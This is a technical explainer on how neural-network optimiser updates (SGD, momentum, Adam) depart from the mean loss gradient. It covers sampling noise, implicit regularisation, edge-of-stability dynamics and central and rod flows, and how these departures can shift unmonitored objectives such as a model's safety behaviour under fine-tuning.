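# Where neural-network updates depart from the mean training-loss gradient, and which departures are systematic

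## What off-gradient motion is and when it adds up

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of N examples. The training loss L(θ) measures these errors as the average of a per-example loss over the N examples, where θ is the vector of parameters. The gradient of L is the vector of its partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so the textbook method subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from θ at every step.

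Real optimisers depart from this recipe. They estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time, mix in gradients from earlier steps, rescale each coordinate, shrink the parameters toward zero, and take steps long enough that the gradient changes along the way. Much of this extra motion cancels over a long run, but the rest can change properties of the network that nobody measures during training, such as its loss on a small subgroup or how reliably it refuses dangerous requests.

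### The update rules

The mean gradient G = ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss over the whole training set at the current parameters. Computing G exactly takes a pass through all N examples, so practitioners average the gradients of a minibatch of B examples instead. This gives g = G + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error. With independent draws, ξ has mean zero and covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). The learning rate η scales the step. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes how G changes as the parameters move, and its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness.

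Most neural-network training uses one of four update rules. In the table, t counts steps from 1, the running averages m and v start at zero, and squares, roots and divisions apply to each coordinate separately.

| Optimiser | Running quantities | Update Δθₜ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | −η gₜ |
| SGD with momentum | mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + gₜ | −η mₜ |
| Adam | mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1−β₁) gₜ and vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1−β₂) gₜ² | −η m̂ₜ / √(v̂ₜ + ε) |
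| AdamW | as Adam | −η [ m̂ₜ / √(v̂ₜ + ε) + λ θₜ ] |

The hats mark a correction for starting m and v at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1−β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1−β₂ᵗ). SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent. Momentum adds up past gradients with weights that shrink by a factor β per step. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, divides such a sum by the recent typical size of each coordinate's gradient. AdamW, from Loshchilov and Hutter, adds weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero with strength λ. The conventions follow *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025), which leaves the momentum sum unnormalised and puts the small constant ε inside the root; Kingma and Ba put it outside. Another common form of weight decay, used in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021), adds λθ to the gradient before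 it enters the momentum sum.

### The off-gradient component

Subtract from an update its projection onto the mean gradient, and what remains is the off-gradient component:

Δθ⊥ = Δθ − (G·Δθ / ‖G‖²) G

For plain SGD, this leaves −η times the part of ξ orthogonal to G, which can be most of the step. McCandlish and colleagues show that the expected squared length of ξ, relative to that of G, is tr(Σ)/(B‖G‖²), so the noise is longer than G when the batch size is below tr(Σ)/‖G‖². G spans only one dimension of the parameter space, and nearly all of the noise usually falls outside it. They also found that this batch-size threshold rises as the loss falls, so at a fixed batch size the off-gradient share grows during training.

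The off-gradient component of an SGD step averages to zero over fresh minibatches drawn from the same state, but Adam's does not. For example, suppose there are two parameters, with G = (1, 0.1) and no sampling noise. Adam's first step divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own magnitude, so the parameters move by −η(1, 1), about 39 degrees away from −G. Repeating the step from the same state would give the same result every time. Off-gradient motion is systematic when its average over fresh draws from the same state is not zero.

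### One step and a whole path

The projection compares a single step with the mean gradient at a single point. Another method compares the whole path with gradient flow, the curve that the parameters would follow if they moved continuously down the mean gradient. An optimiser can match closely on either comparison without doing so on the other.

Gradient descent on the full training set, without momentum, passes the first one exactly. Every update is −ηG and the off-gradient component is zero. Gradient flow that runs for a time η from the same point nevertheless ends elsewhere, because the gradient turns along the way. It ends at

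θ − ηG + (η²/2) HG,

up to terms of order η³, and the gap is parallel to G only if G happens to be an eigenvector of the Hessian. On the loss ½(x² + 10y²), starting at (1, 1) with η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent lands on (0.9, 0), while gradient flow reaches about (0.905, 0.368). (A modified loss, which adds a correction term to L, can absorb much of this gap.)

How large the gap grows in a real network is partly an empirical question. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats it as open, though in its experiments in basic settings, a smaller step size often changed the trajectory only slightly. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, for one network, runs at η = 0.01 and η = 0.02 both followed the gradient-flow path until the sharpness reached 2/η. Neither result covers minibatches or Adam.

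By contrast, SGD with a very small learning rate takes noisy steps, but the noise adds up to little over a fixed training time. Lowering η shrinks the signal and the noise in each step by the same factor, so the step's direction stays just as noisy. Over T steps, or a training time of ηT, the summed noise has covariance of roughly η·(ηT)·Σ/B. If the training time is fixed, the noise therefore disappears from the path as η goes to zero. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, derive the same limit from an exact equation for the distribution of the parameters under SGD.

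Both yardsticks depend on a choice of inner product, because steepest ascent means the largest rise per unit of distance and the inner product defines distance. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives the gradient under a metric defined by a positive definite matrix A as A⁻¹ times the vector of partial derivatives. The vector of partial derivatives alone is the gradient under Euclidean distance in the chosen parameters. Changing the units of one weight can change the direction of this gradient. If a weight w is rewritten as 10u, the derivative with respect to u is ten times larger, so a gradient step in u moves w a hundred times as far as before, while the other weights move as they did.

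*Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2024) uses this freedom to design optimisers by choosing a norm that suits the network's architecture and taking the steepest step under that norm. Such a step is off-gradient under the Euclidean norm but exactly on-gradient under the chosen one. The definition of Δθ⊥ above uses the Euclidean inner product on the stored parameters by convention, so describing an optimiser's steps as "off-gradient" is not a criticism of it.

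### The expected change in an unmonitored objective

Let M be any smooth function of the parameters that nobody trains on or measures during training. Expand M to second order around the current parameters and average over the randomness of one step:

E[ΔM] ≈ ∇M·E[Δθ] + ½ tr(∇²M E[ΔθΔθᵀ])

The first term is the rate at which M changes along the average displacement, so it does not depend on the inner product. The second term weights the curvature of M, ∇²M, by the mean square of the step in each direction.

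McCandlish and colleagues work out the case in which M is the training loss itself and the optimiser is SGD. The expected change is then −η‖G‖² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B): a gain from descending, a cost because the slope changes along the step, and a further cost from noise. For a general M, the loss of one group of examples included, the same algebra gives

E[ΔM] ≈ −η ∇M·G + ½η² (Gᵀ∇²M G + tr(∇²M Σ)/B)

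The term −η∇M·G is the change in M that comes directly from training on L wherever the two gradients overlap. It is not off-gradient motion, so an experimenter who wants to attribute a change in M to the optimiser has to subtract it first.

Off-gradient motion therefore matters at first order only if its average has a component along ∇M. Suppose the gradient estimate has a constant bias b as well as noise. *A hitchhiker's guide to Poisson gradient estimation* (2026) uses this decomposition to judge gradient estimators by their expected effect on the loss after one step. Of these two errors, only b enters the first-order term, as −η∇M·b. If b pointed in a random direction, it would hardly matter. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate that a random unit vector in n dimensions has a squared projection of about d/n onto any fixed subspace of dimension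 d. With a billion parameters and a single direction ∇M, the typical overlap is √(1/n), or about 0.00003. They present this as a null model and then argue against it because real updates are highly structured. The same objection applies to optimiser biases, which depend on curvature, gradient scale and the weights.

Noise with zero mean can also change M through curvature. Springer and colleagues let M be the loss on a safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and measure its curvature with the Fisher information matrix F, which records how strongly each direction in parameter space changes the model's output probabilities. A step of length η in a random direction raises M by η²/(2n)·tr(F) on average. This change is positive because they assume the model starts at the optimum for that behaviour, where every direction is flat or uphill. Away from an optimum, ∇²M can have negative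 eigenvalues, and noise along those directions lowers M on average.

If ∇²M and Σ stay roughly constant, T steps of sampling noise change the expected value of M by ½Tη² tr(∇²M Σ)/B, so M drifts in proportion to T even though the parameters only diffuse.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the noise is distributed across directions. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) lists the covariances that theorists commonly assume for SGD noise and notes that each makes the noise-induced change in loss depend on a different statistic of the Hessian. Noise of equal strength σ² in every direction changes the loss in proportion to σ² tr(H), and noise with covariance σ²H changes it in proportion to σ² tr(H²). For the change in M rather than L, the second assumption gives σ² tr(∇²M H). Such noise affects M mainly through directions in which L is also curved, so it would have little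 effect on an M whose curvature lies in directions where L is flat.

M can even be a component of the gradient of L. Noise then shifts the average gradient at later steps through the third derivatives of the loss, so a source with zero mean at every step can still produce a drift over many steps.

### Drift against diffusion

A small systematic push along ∇M is hard to notice beside the noise in any one step. Suppose each step along this direction has a random spread of s = 0.001 and a constant bias of b = 0.00001, a hundredth of the spread. After T steps, the bias has moved the parameters by bT, while the random parts have partly canceled and typically add up to about s√T.

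| Steps | Displacement from bias | Typical displacement from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 |

The two displacements are equal at T = (s/b)² = 10,000. An experimenter averaging steps from fresh minibatches at one fixed state also needs 10,000 draws before the standard error falls to the size of the bias, and 40,000 before the bias is twice the standard error. Multiplying the displacements by ‖∇M‖ gives the effect on M, as long as ∇M stays about constant.

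Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove a version of this separation for a network's predictions on test data. They split each minibatch gradient into its conditional mean given the past and a fluctuation around that mean. With step size η, batch size b and total training time T (the number of steps times η), the means contribute at most in proportion to T and the fluctuations in proportion to √(ηT/b). The fluctuations need not be independent, as long as each has zero mean given the past. The conditional means include ordinary descent along the mean gradient, however, so the theorem gives the growth rates but does not show that any off-gradient source is biased.

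*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, proves that T independent zero-mean steps give an expected squared displacement of η²Tv, where v is the mean squared length of a step before scaling by η. The paper calls this parameter drift, though physicists would usually call it diffusion. The study also gives an example of a systematic contribution to the update that persists as the task signal weakens. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by how much the reward varied between attempts at the same prompt. The task gradient shrank with that variation, while the gradient from the regularisers, the penalty and bonus terms that limit how the model changes, stayed the same size in all six groups. Where rewards hardly varied, the regularisers dominated the update.

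### What changes when the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the noise is independent from step to step, the bias is constant, and nothing pulls the parameters back.

Independence fails in almost every ordinary run, because practitioners shuffle the data and go through all of it once per epoch. If the weights stayed fixed during an epoch, the minibatch gradients would average to G exactly and the noise would sum to zero. Errors within an epoch are therefore slightly anti-correlated. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) derive a formula for these correlations in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, and it closely fits the correlations they measured late in training over 20 epochs of 1,000 steps each. With 1,000 steps per epoch, the accumulated noise in the example would peak at about 0.016 in mid-epoch and return to zero at the end, and the bias would exceed that peak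 after about 1,600 steps instead of 10,000. The cancellation is imperfect because the weights do move. Kühn and Rosenow find that it reduces the spread of the weights in relatively flat directions and makes no difference above a certain curvature.

Positive correlation between updates delays the crossover. Momentum spreads each sampling error over many steps, and with β = 0.9 the long-run variance per step is 19 times the variance of a single update. A bias of 0.00001 per update then takes 190,000 steps to equal the typical accumulated noise.

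Measured trajectories do not follow the square-root law closely either. Kunin and colleagues resumed training five convolutional image networks whose performance had already converged. The squared distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps, with an exponent c that differed from the 1 expected for Brownian motion. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports growth faster than Brownian early in training and slower later. The displacement from a constant bias still eventually outgrows the noise for any c below 2, but the time this takes is sensitive to c. In the example, it takes about 2,200 steps at c = 0.8 and 100,000 at c = 1.2. However, these studies measured total displacement, so an exponent above 1 is weak evidence about the noise alone, because a steady drift would also raise it.

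A bias adds up much less if it changes direction. If it takes a new random direction every 1,000 steps, a million steps carry the parameters about 0.3 units instead of 10, less than the noise does. Displacement can also grow faster than linearly. Springer and colleagues consider fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a new task) whose gradient is at first orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety. If the curvature of the new loss turns the gradient toward those directions, the displacement along them grows with the square of training time, and the damage to safety grows with the fourth power of that time. This happens under gradient flow, so it is not off-gradient motion, but it shows that zero overlap with ∇M at the start does not guarantee that the overlap stays small.

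The experimental support for that mechanism is partial. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets, and harmfulness rose in every case. Under full fine-tuning, a score measuring the overlap between the weight changes and the safety-sensitive directions clearly separated all but one of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. The separation was not clear under LoRA, a method that restricts updates to low-rank matrices. The researchers could not compute the curvature coupling that the theory depends on because it required too much computation.

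A restoring force has the largest effect on how bias and noise accumulate. Suppose the training loss pulls the parameters back at each step by a fraction κ of their displacement; along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature h, κ = ηh. The displacement from bias then levels off at b/κ, and the displacement from noise at about s/√(2κ). With κ = 0.01 those limits are 0.001 and 0.007, so the noise hides the bias however long the run. With κ = 0.000001 they are 10 and 0.7. Ignashin and colleagues derive the same division for SGD near a critical point of the loss: the variance stays bounded in sharply curved directions and grows in proportion to the number of steps in nearly flat ones. Their experiments on vision and language models show a clear qualitative separation between the two. The derivation assumes that the noise in each direction is roughly proportional to the curvature there, so the variance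 in flat directions grows slowly.

A minimiser manifold is a connected set of parameter settings that all reach the minimum training loss, so the restoring force along it is exactly zero. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) analyses a network that keeps learning from new samples after it has reached its best performance. The network's parameters diffuse along the manifold while task performance stays the same. The diffusion rate is proportional to η² if the sampling noise has a component along the manifold, and to η³ if the noise acts only through fluctuations off the manifold. This motion does not change the training loss, and the loss does not oppose a bias along the manifold, even where M varies along it.

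## Finite step size and the departure from the gradient-flow path

Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise, momentum or rescaling, so its path can differ from gradient flow only because of its step size. When the learning rate η is small, the difference is like adding a small term to the loss. At many practical learning rates, the parameters instead oscillate across a valley in the loss, which pushes them toward lower curvature.

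### Backward error analysis

Ordinary error analysis measures how far a numerical method strays from the equation it approximates. Backward error analysis looks for a slightly different equation that the method follows more closely. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied it to gradient descent, the simplest numerical method for following gradient flow.

Suppose that the parameters follow a corrected flow dθ/dt = −G + ηf₁, where f₁ is unknown. The acceleration along this flow is HG to leading order, because the velocity is about −G and G itself changes at the rate −HG. Expanding the path over a time η gives

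θ(η) = θ − ηG + η²(f₁ + ½HG) + terms of order η³.

Gradient descent lands on θ − ηG. The two agree to second order if f₁ = −½HG. Since the gradient of ‖G‖² is 2HG, this correction equals −¼∇‖G‖², and the corrected flow is gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Flow on the modified loss reduces the error in one step from order η² to order η³. In the earlier quadratic example, gradient descent lands on (0.9, 0), gradient flow reaches (0.905, 0.368), and flow on the modified loss reaches about (0.900, 0.223). The correction removes nearly all of the error in the flat direction but less than half of it in the steep one.

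The added term penalises steep parts of the loss surface, an effect Barrett and Dherin call implicit gradient regularisation. The term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minimisers as L. Barrett and Dherin show that local minima of L are also local minima of the modified loss, so the term does not help gradient descent escape them. But if there are many minimisers, the term can change which one the path reaches.

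Barrett and Dherin demonstrate this with a two-parameter model, f(x) = abx, and one training example. With x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimiser. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² exactly constant, but each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², which is below 1 until the loss reaches zero. The sharpness at a minimiser is a² + b², so shrinking the gap between a² and b² leads to a flatter minimum.

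| Path | Final a² − b² | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 3.95 | 4.43 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.45 | 2.81 | 3.45 |

The training loss is zero at all three endpoints, so it gives no sign that the imbalance has changed.

Barrett and Dherin trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits and ResNets (a type of convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 images, and found that higher learning rates led to flatter regions and lower test error. Because changing the learning rate has other effects too, they also added μ‖∇L‖² to the loss explicitly, with μ free to exceed η/4. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet. A penalty of this form can therefore change how a network performs on new data, but the experiment does not show how much of the effect the implicit penalty produces at its ordinary strength.

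### Where the expansion fails

Along a single direction with constant curvature h, the full correction has a closed form. Gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step. A flow with curvature k multiplies it by e^(−ηk) over the same time. Matching the two requires

k = −ln(1 − ηh)/η = h + ηh²/2 + η²h³/3 + …

The second term is Barrett and Dherin's correction. The series converges only when ηh is below 1. When ηh is above 1, 1 − ηh is negative, so gradient descent jumps over the minimum at every step. A smooth flow along a line cannot do this, because it would have to pass through the minimum, where it stops.

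For a general loss, Barrett and Dherin cite a standard result that puts the valid range of learning rates below η₀ = CR/K, where K bounds the gradient within a distance R of the starting point and C is a constant. They could not calculate this limit for a network, but argued from their experiments that the valid range overlaps substantially with commonly used learning rates.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tested the modified loss more directly by comparing whole training paths. Early in training, the modified loss predicted the path of gradient descent slightly better than gradient flow did, but it failed once the sharpness reached 2/η, where most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow originates. This is compatible with Barrett and Dherin's experiments, because if training cannot settle where the sharpness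 exceeds 2/η, higher learning rates will lead to flatter minima whether or not the formula (η/4)‖∇L‖² is accurate. Their comparisons across learning rates are therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

### The edge of stability

The threshold comes from the same one-dimensional quadratic, L = ½hx², on which the update is

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)xₜ.

If ηh lies between 0 and 1, x shrinks without changing sign. Between 1 and 2, x changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2, the multiplier is below −1, so x changes sign and grows. With η = 0.01, the threshold is h = 200. A curvature of 210 gives a multiplier of −1.1, which magnifies x about 117 times in 50 steps. In the table above, gradient flow ends at a minimum with a sharpness of 4.46, just above 2/0.45 = 4.44, so gradient descent at η = 0.45 could not have settled there.

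On a quadratic, this growth continues indefinitely, but in neural networks it stops. Sharpness tends to rise during training, which researchers call progressive sharpening and Cohen and colleagues describe as theoretically unexplained. Once sharpness passes 2/η, the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude and the training loss starts to rise. The sharpness then drops quickly back below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle repeats. The loss still falls over many cycles, and this regime is called the edge of stability. In one of Cohen and colleagues' runs, a vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers) trained at η = 0.01 reached the threshold sharpness of 200 after about 2,900 steps. A second Hessian eigenvalue reached 200 about 700 steps later, and the parameters then oscillated in two directions at once.

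### Central flow

The drop in sharpness comes from the third derivatives of the loss. For example, the loss ½zx² with z > 0 forms a valley, where x is the position across the valley and z is both the position along it and the curvature across it. The derivative with respect to z is ½x², which is positive on either side of the valley floor. As the parameters jump back and forth across the valley, every step lowers z and therefore the curvature.

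The general argument has the same form. Write the parameters as θ̄ + xu, where θ̄ is the local average over the oscillation, u is the sharpest direction and x is the displacement along it. If S denotes the sharpness, then

∇L(θ̄ + xu) = ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + terms of order x³.

Averaged over the oscillation, the middle term cancels because x is positive as often as it is negative. The next term survives because x² is never negative. If the average of x² is σ², the smoothed path follows

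dθ̄/dt = −[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

with one step corresponding to a time η. Cohen and colleagues call this the central flow. It is gradient flow plus a push toward lower sharpness, and the size of the oscillation sets the strength of the push.

The flow does not yet determine σ². Cohen and colleagues obtain it from the observation that sharpness stays near 2/η. The push must then exactly offset the rate at which gradient flow would raise S, so

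σ² = 2(−∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖².

If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and training returns to ordinary gradient flow. When several directions oscillate, σ² becomes a covariance matrix, found by solving a small constrained optimisation problem at each moment.

Substituting σ² back into the flow removes the entire component of ∇L along ∇S. The push is therefore as large as that component, whereas the correction from backward error analysis shrinks relative to the gradient as η goes to zero. In the central flow, the learning rate sets both the speed of motion and, through 2/η, the region in which the path may move. Lowering η during a run enlarges that region.

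Cohen and colleagues tested the account on six architectures. They trained a plain convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on a subset of CIFAR-10, and trained a recurrent LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba sequence model to sort short sequences. They used both squared-error and cross-entropy loss for each, and started the real optimiser, the central flow and gradient flow from the same parameters. Gradient descent generally stayed close to its central flow in parameter space, much closer than it did to gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillations. The variance prediction is a demanding test because the formula for σ² uses only derivatives of the loss on the smooth path and no measurements of the oscillation.

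The approximation worsens at very high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with kinks, such as those ReLU activations create by setting negative inputs to zero. It is often less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error. The derivation is informal and doesn't cover minibatches or momentum. The networks tested were small because following the flow requires repeatedly computing Hessian eigenvectors and third derivatives. Cohen and colleagues expect the same behaviour in larger networks, since others have observed the edge of stability there, but they could not test the flow at that scale.

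### Rod flow

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it leaves out the cycles in which real sharpness rises and falls around the threshold. Rod flow keeps them. It represents two consecutive parameter settings as the ends of a rod, then follows the rod's midpoint and its half-length vector δ. For small δ, with t counted in steps,

dδ/dt ≈ (ηH − 2I)δ,

so the rod grows in directions where the curvature exceeds 2/η and shrinks in all others. The midpoint moves down the average of the gradients at the two ends, which produces the same push toward lower sharpness.

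The first version of rod flow worked only if it started after training had settled at the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, attribute this limitation to the quantity it tracked. The displacement between consecutive steps has a steady part from ordinary descent and a part that reverses every step, and the original equations used the combined size of both. Near the onset of oscillation, the two parts are similar in size and their product changes sign every step, so the combined quantity does not vary smoothly, although the model requires it to. The new equations track only the part that reverses.

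Rounding errors also matter at the onset. In exact arithmetic, the oscillation would fade almost to zero while training is stable and would take longer to grow back. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding keeps it at about 10⁻⁸, so Regis and Chewi impose a minimum length on the rod. With both changes, rod flow follows gradient descent through the transition.

Averaging over time links rod flow to the central flow. For a single sharp direction, rod flow reduces to a pair of equations in which excess sharpness makes the oscillation grow and the oscillation reduces the sharpness. These have the same form as the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. Over one cycle, the excess sharpness averages to zero and the squared amplitude averages to exactly the σ² of the central flow. In a numerical check with two sharp directions, averaging the rod over 250 steps reduced a normalised distance between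 its covariance and that of the central flow to 0.06, from 0.69 for a single step.

Regis and Chewi trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. Rod flow and central flow both stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod flow was three to four times closer than the next-best model on the first two networks, but central flow was slightly better on the transformer. Each additional direction at the threshold made tracking harder. In a longer run on the fully connected network, the tracking error rose about tenfold when the second direction reached the threshold and about twofold when the third did.

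### Thresholds for momentum and Adam

Momentum raises the threshold because it averages gradients that point in opposite directions. If the gradient reverses at every step, an exponential average with coefficient β settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the gradient's size. At β = 0.9 this is one nineteenth, so the curvature can be 19 times as high before the oscillation grows. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) gives the resulting threshold as (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β). The unnormalised momentum sum used for SGD above takes steps that are 1/(1 − β) times as long at the same η, which lowers its threshold to 2(1 + β)/η.

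For Adam, the relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian of the training loss and P is the diagonal matrix of the square roots by which Adam divides its steps. RMSProp is Adam without momentum.

| Optimiser | Curvature measure | Threshold | At β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η | 2/η |
| Momentum, unnormalised sum | Sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η |
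| Momentum, exponential average | Sharpness | (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β) | 38/η |
| RMSProp | Preconditioned sharpness | 2/η | 2/η |
| Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) | 38/η |

The earlier rod flow for Adam failed at high values of β₁, and on the fully connected network it was demonstrated only up to β₁ = 0.8. The revised version works at the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. In full-batch training of the same three kinds of network, the preconditioned sharpness stayed within a few percent of 38/η. The revised work also includes the first central flow for Adam.

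However, Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, found that preconditioned sharpness can stay well above this threshold, particularly without momentum. The largest eigenvalue may belong to a direction in which the gradient is almost zero, so the optimiser hardly moves along it. Curvature along the preconditioned gradient stayed much closer to the threshold. They also observed consecutive full-batch gradients repeatedly pointing in nearly opposite directions, in networks up to the size of GPT-2 medium.

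Adam's preconditioned sharpness can also return to its threshold without the weights moving to a flatter region. When oscillations enlarge the gradients, the running average v grows, the steps shrink and the preconditioned sharpness falls, even if H stays constant. Fong and Yang prove that this feedback operates on simple quadratics, where H cannot change. In an RMSProp run that Regis and Chewi report in the Adam paper, ordinary sharpness kept rising while preconditioned sharpness stayed near its threshold. A stable preconditioned sharpness is therefore weaker evidence of a push toward flat regions than a stable sharpness under gradient descent. But RMSProp does have such a push. When Cohen and colleagues removed it from their simulated central flow, the path entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and made slower progress.

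### Whether the push keeps its direction

Full-batch training uses no random draws, so every departure from gradient flow is systematic by definition. The oscillation along u still cancels over time because it reverses at every step, but the push along −∇S does not, because it depends on x² and so has the same sign on both sides of the valley. That push lasts as long as ordinary descent would otherwise raise the sharpness.

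The effect on an unmonitored objective M follows from the central flow. Along the smoothed path, the push changes M at the rate

−½σ² ∇M·∇S.

The push lowers M if M increases with sharpness and raises M if it decreases with sharpness. The oscillation also shifts the average value of M by about ½σ² uᵀ(∇²M)u, but this shift disappears when the oscillation dies down or the experimenter averages the parameters, leaving only the displacement of the smoothed path. The push holds sharpness near 2/η without steadily lowering it, and its effect accumulates as a growing distance from where gradient flow would have gone.

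*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) proves part of this process for least-squares problems that have more parameters than outputs to fit. Under geometric assumptions about the minimisers, gradient descent with a large step also performs a slower gradient descent on the sharpness as it moves along the minimiser manifold. The step size of this slower descent is proportional to the squared oscillation. If η is below 2/S*, where S* is the lowest sharpness on the nearby part of the manifold, the parameters settle at a stable minimum that need not be the flattest. At η = 2/S* they approach the flattest minimum slowly, and just above that value they end up alternating between two points on either side of it. The run at η = 0.45 in the two-parameter model is an example of the first case, since it stops at a sharpness of 3.45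 although the flattest minimum has a sharpness of 2.

With minibatches, the modified loss has another term that comes from differences between batch gradients. Cohen and colleagues note earlier evidence that the pressure toward low curvature is stronger with minibatches, but their equations do not cover this case.

### Sharpness and rescaled weights

A common objection to explanations based on sharpness is that the same function can have almost any sharpness, depending on the weights that represent it. In the model f(x) = abx, the settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, but their sharpness on the earlier training example is 2 and about 100. ReLU networks have the same freedom, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the outputs unchanged. Low sharpness therefore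 cannot by itself explain why a network generalises well or treats a subgroup fairly.

The threshold S < 2/η holds despite the objection, because gradient descent also depends on the scale of the weights, and S is measured in the same coordinates as the steps. With η = 0.05 the limit is 40, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), even though both settings compute the same function. Sharpness in the stored parameters is therefore the right measure for predicting where the optimiser can stop, though it is a poor guide to how the resulting network behaves.

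If M depends only on the network's outputs, the push cannot change M by moving the weights along a rescaling. All three endpoints in the two-parameter example compute f(x) = x, although their sharpness differs. The same is true of MacDonald and Vidal's main worked example, which factorises a fixed matrix into a product of several others. Every minimiser has the same product, so the push redistributes weight between the factors without changing the function they compute. Their theorem also allows problems whose minimisers agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, where the push could change the outputs on new inputs.

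Evidence from networks suggests that the push from finite step size does more than rescale weights. Cohen and colleagues found that a network's predictions under gradient descent generally matched the central flow, while gradient flow took a different path through function space. Barrett and Dherin's explicit penalty changed test accuracy, which rescaling alone cannot do. Both results concern overall predictions or accuracy, so they don't show whether the push changes the loss on a particular subgroup or a safety behaviour, or in which direction.

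An M that depends on the weights themselves can change even when the outputs do not. For example, (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same product ab, but if compressing the trained model introduces an error of 0.01 in b, the product changes by 0.01 at the first setting and by 0.1 at the second. Further training would also proceed differently from the two settings, because their gradients on new data differ.

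## Minibatch sampling noise

Full-batch gradient descent follows the same path every time it starts from the same parameters. SGD adds a random error ξ to each gradient. This error averages to zero over all possible batches, so one step of SGD has the same expected displacement as one step of gradient descent, −ηG. But over many steps the two methods can end in different places on average, because each error changes the parameters at which SGD computes later gradients.

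### Noise covariance and curvature

With B independent draws, ξ has covariance Σ/B, so quadrupling the batch size halves the typical error. Most training code draws B distinct examples instead, which multiplies the covariance by (N − B)/(N − 1) and removes the noise at B = N.

The noise is usually strongest in the directions where the loss is most curved. To see why, take the squared-error loss ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², where fᵢ is the network's output on example i, yᵢ is the label and rᵢ = fᵢ − yᵢ is the residual. The gradient for this example is rᵢ∇fᵢ. Near a minimum with small residuals,

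Σ ≈ average of rᵢ² ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, and H ≈ average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.

Σ and H combine the same vectors ∇fᵢ with different weights. If the size of the residuals is unrelated to these vectors, then Σ ≈ 2L·H, because the average of rᵢ² is 2L. The noise then also shrinks as the training loss falls.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, compared H and Σ during training for one fully connected network on handwritten digits and two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In all three, the nine leading eigenvectors of Σ spanned almost the same subspace as the nine leading eigenvectors of H. The number is nine because each dataset has ten classes, and the ten differences between each class's average gradient and the overall gradient have a weighted sum of zero, so they span only nine dimensions. The overlap is good evidence that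 Σ and H align in their leading directions in small classifiers, but it doesn't show that they are proportional in the rest of the space. Ignashin and colleagues' variance formula depends on that proportionality, which they treat as an empirical observation.

Where it does hold, with Σ = cH, the loss pulls back hardest in the directions with the most noise. The variance of the parameters along an eigenvector with curvature h then settles at

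ηc / (B(2 − ηh)),

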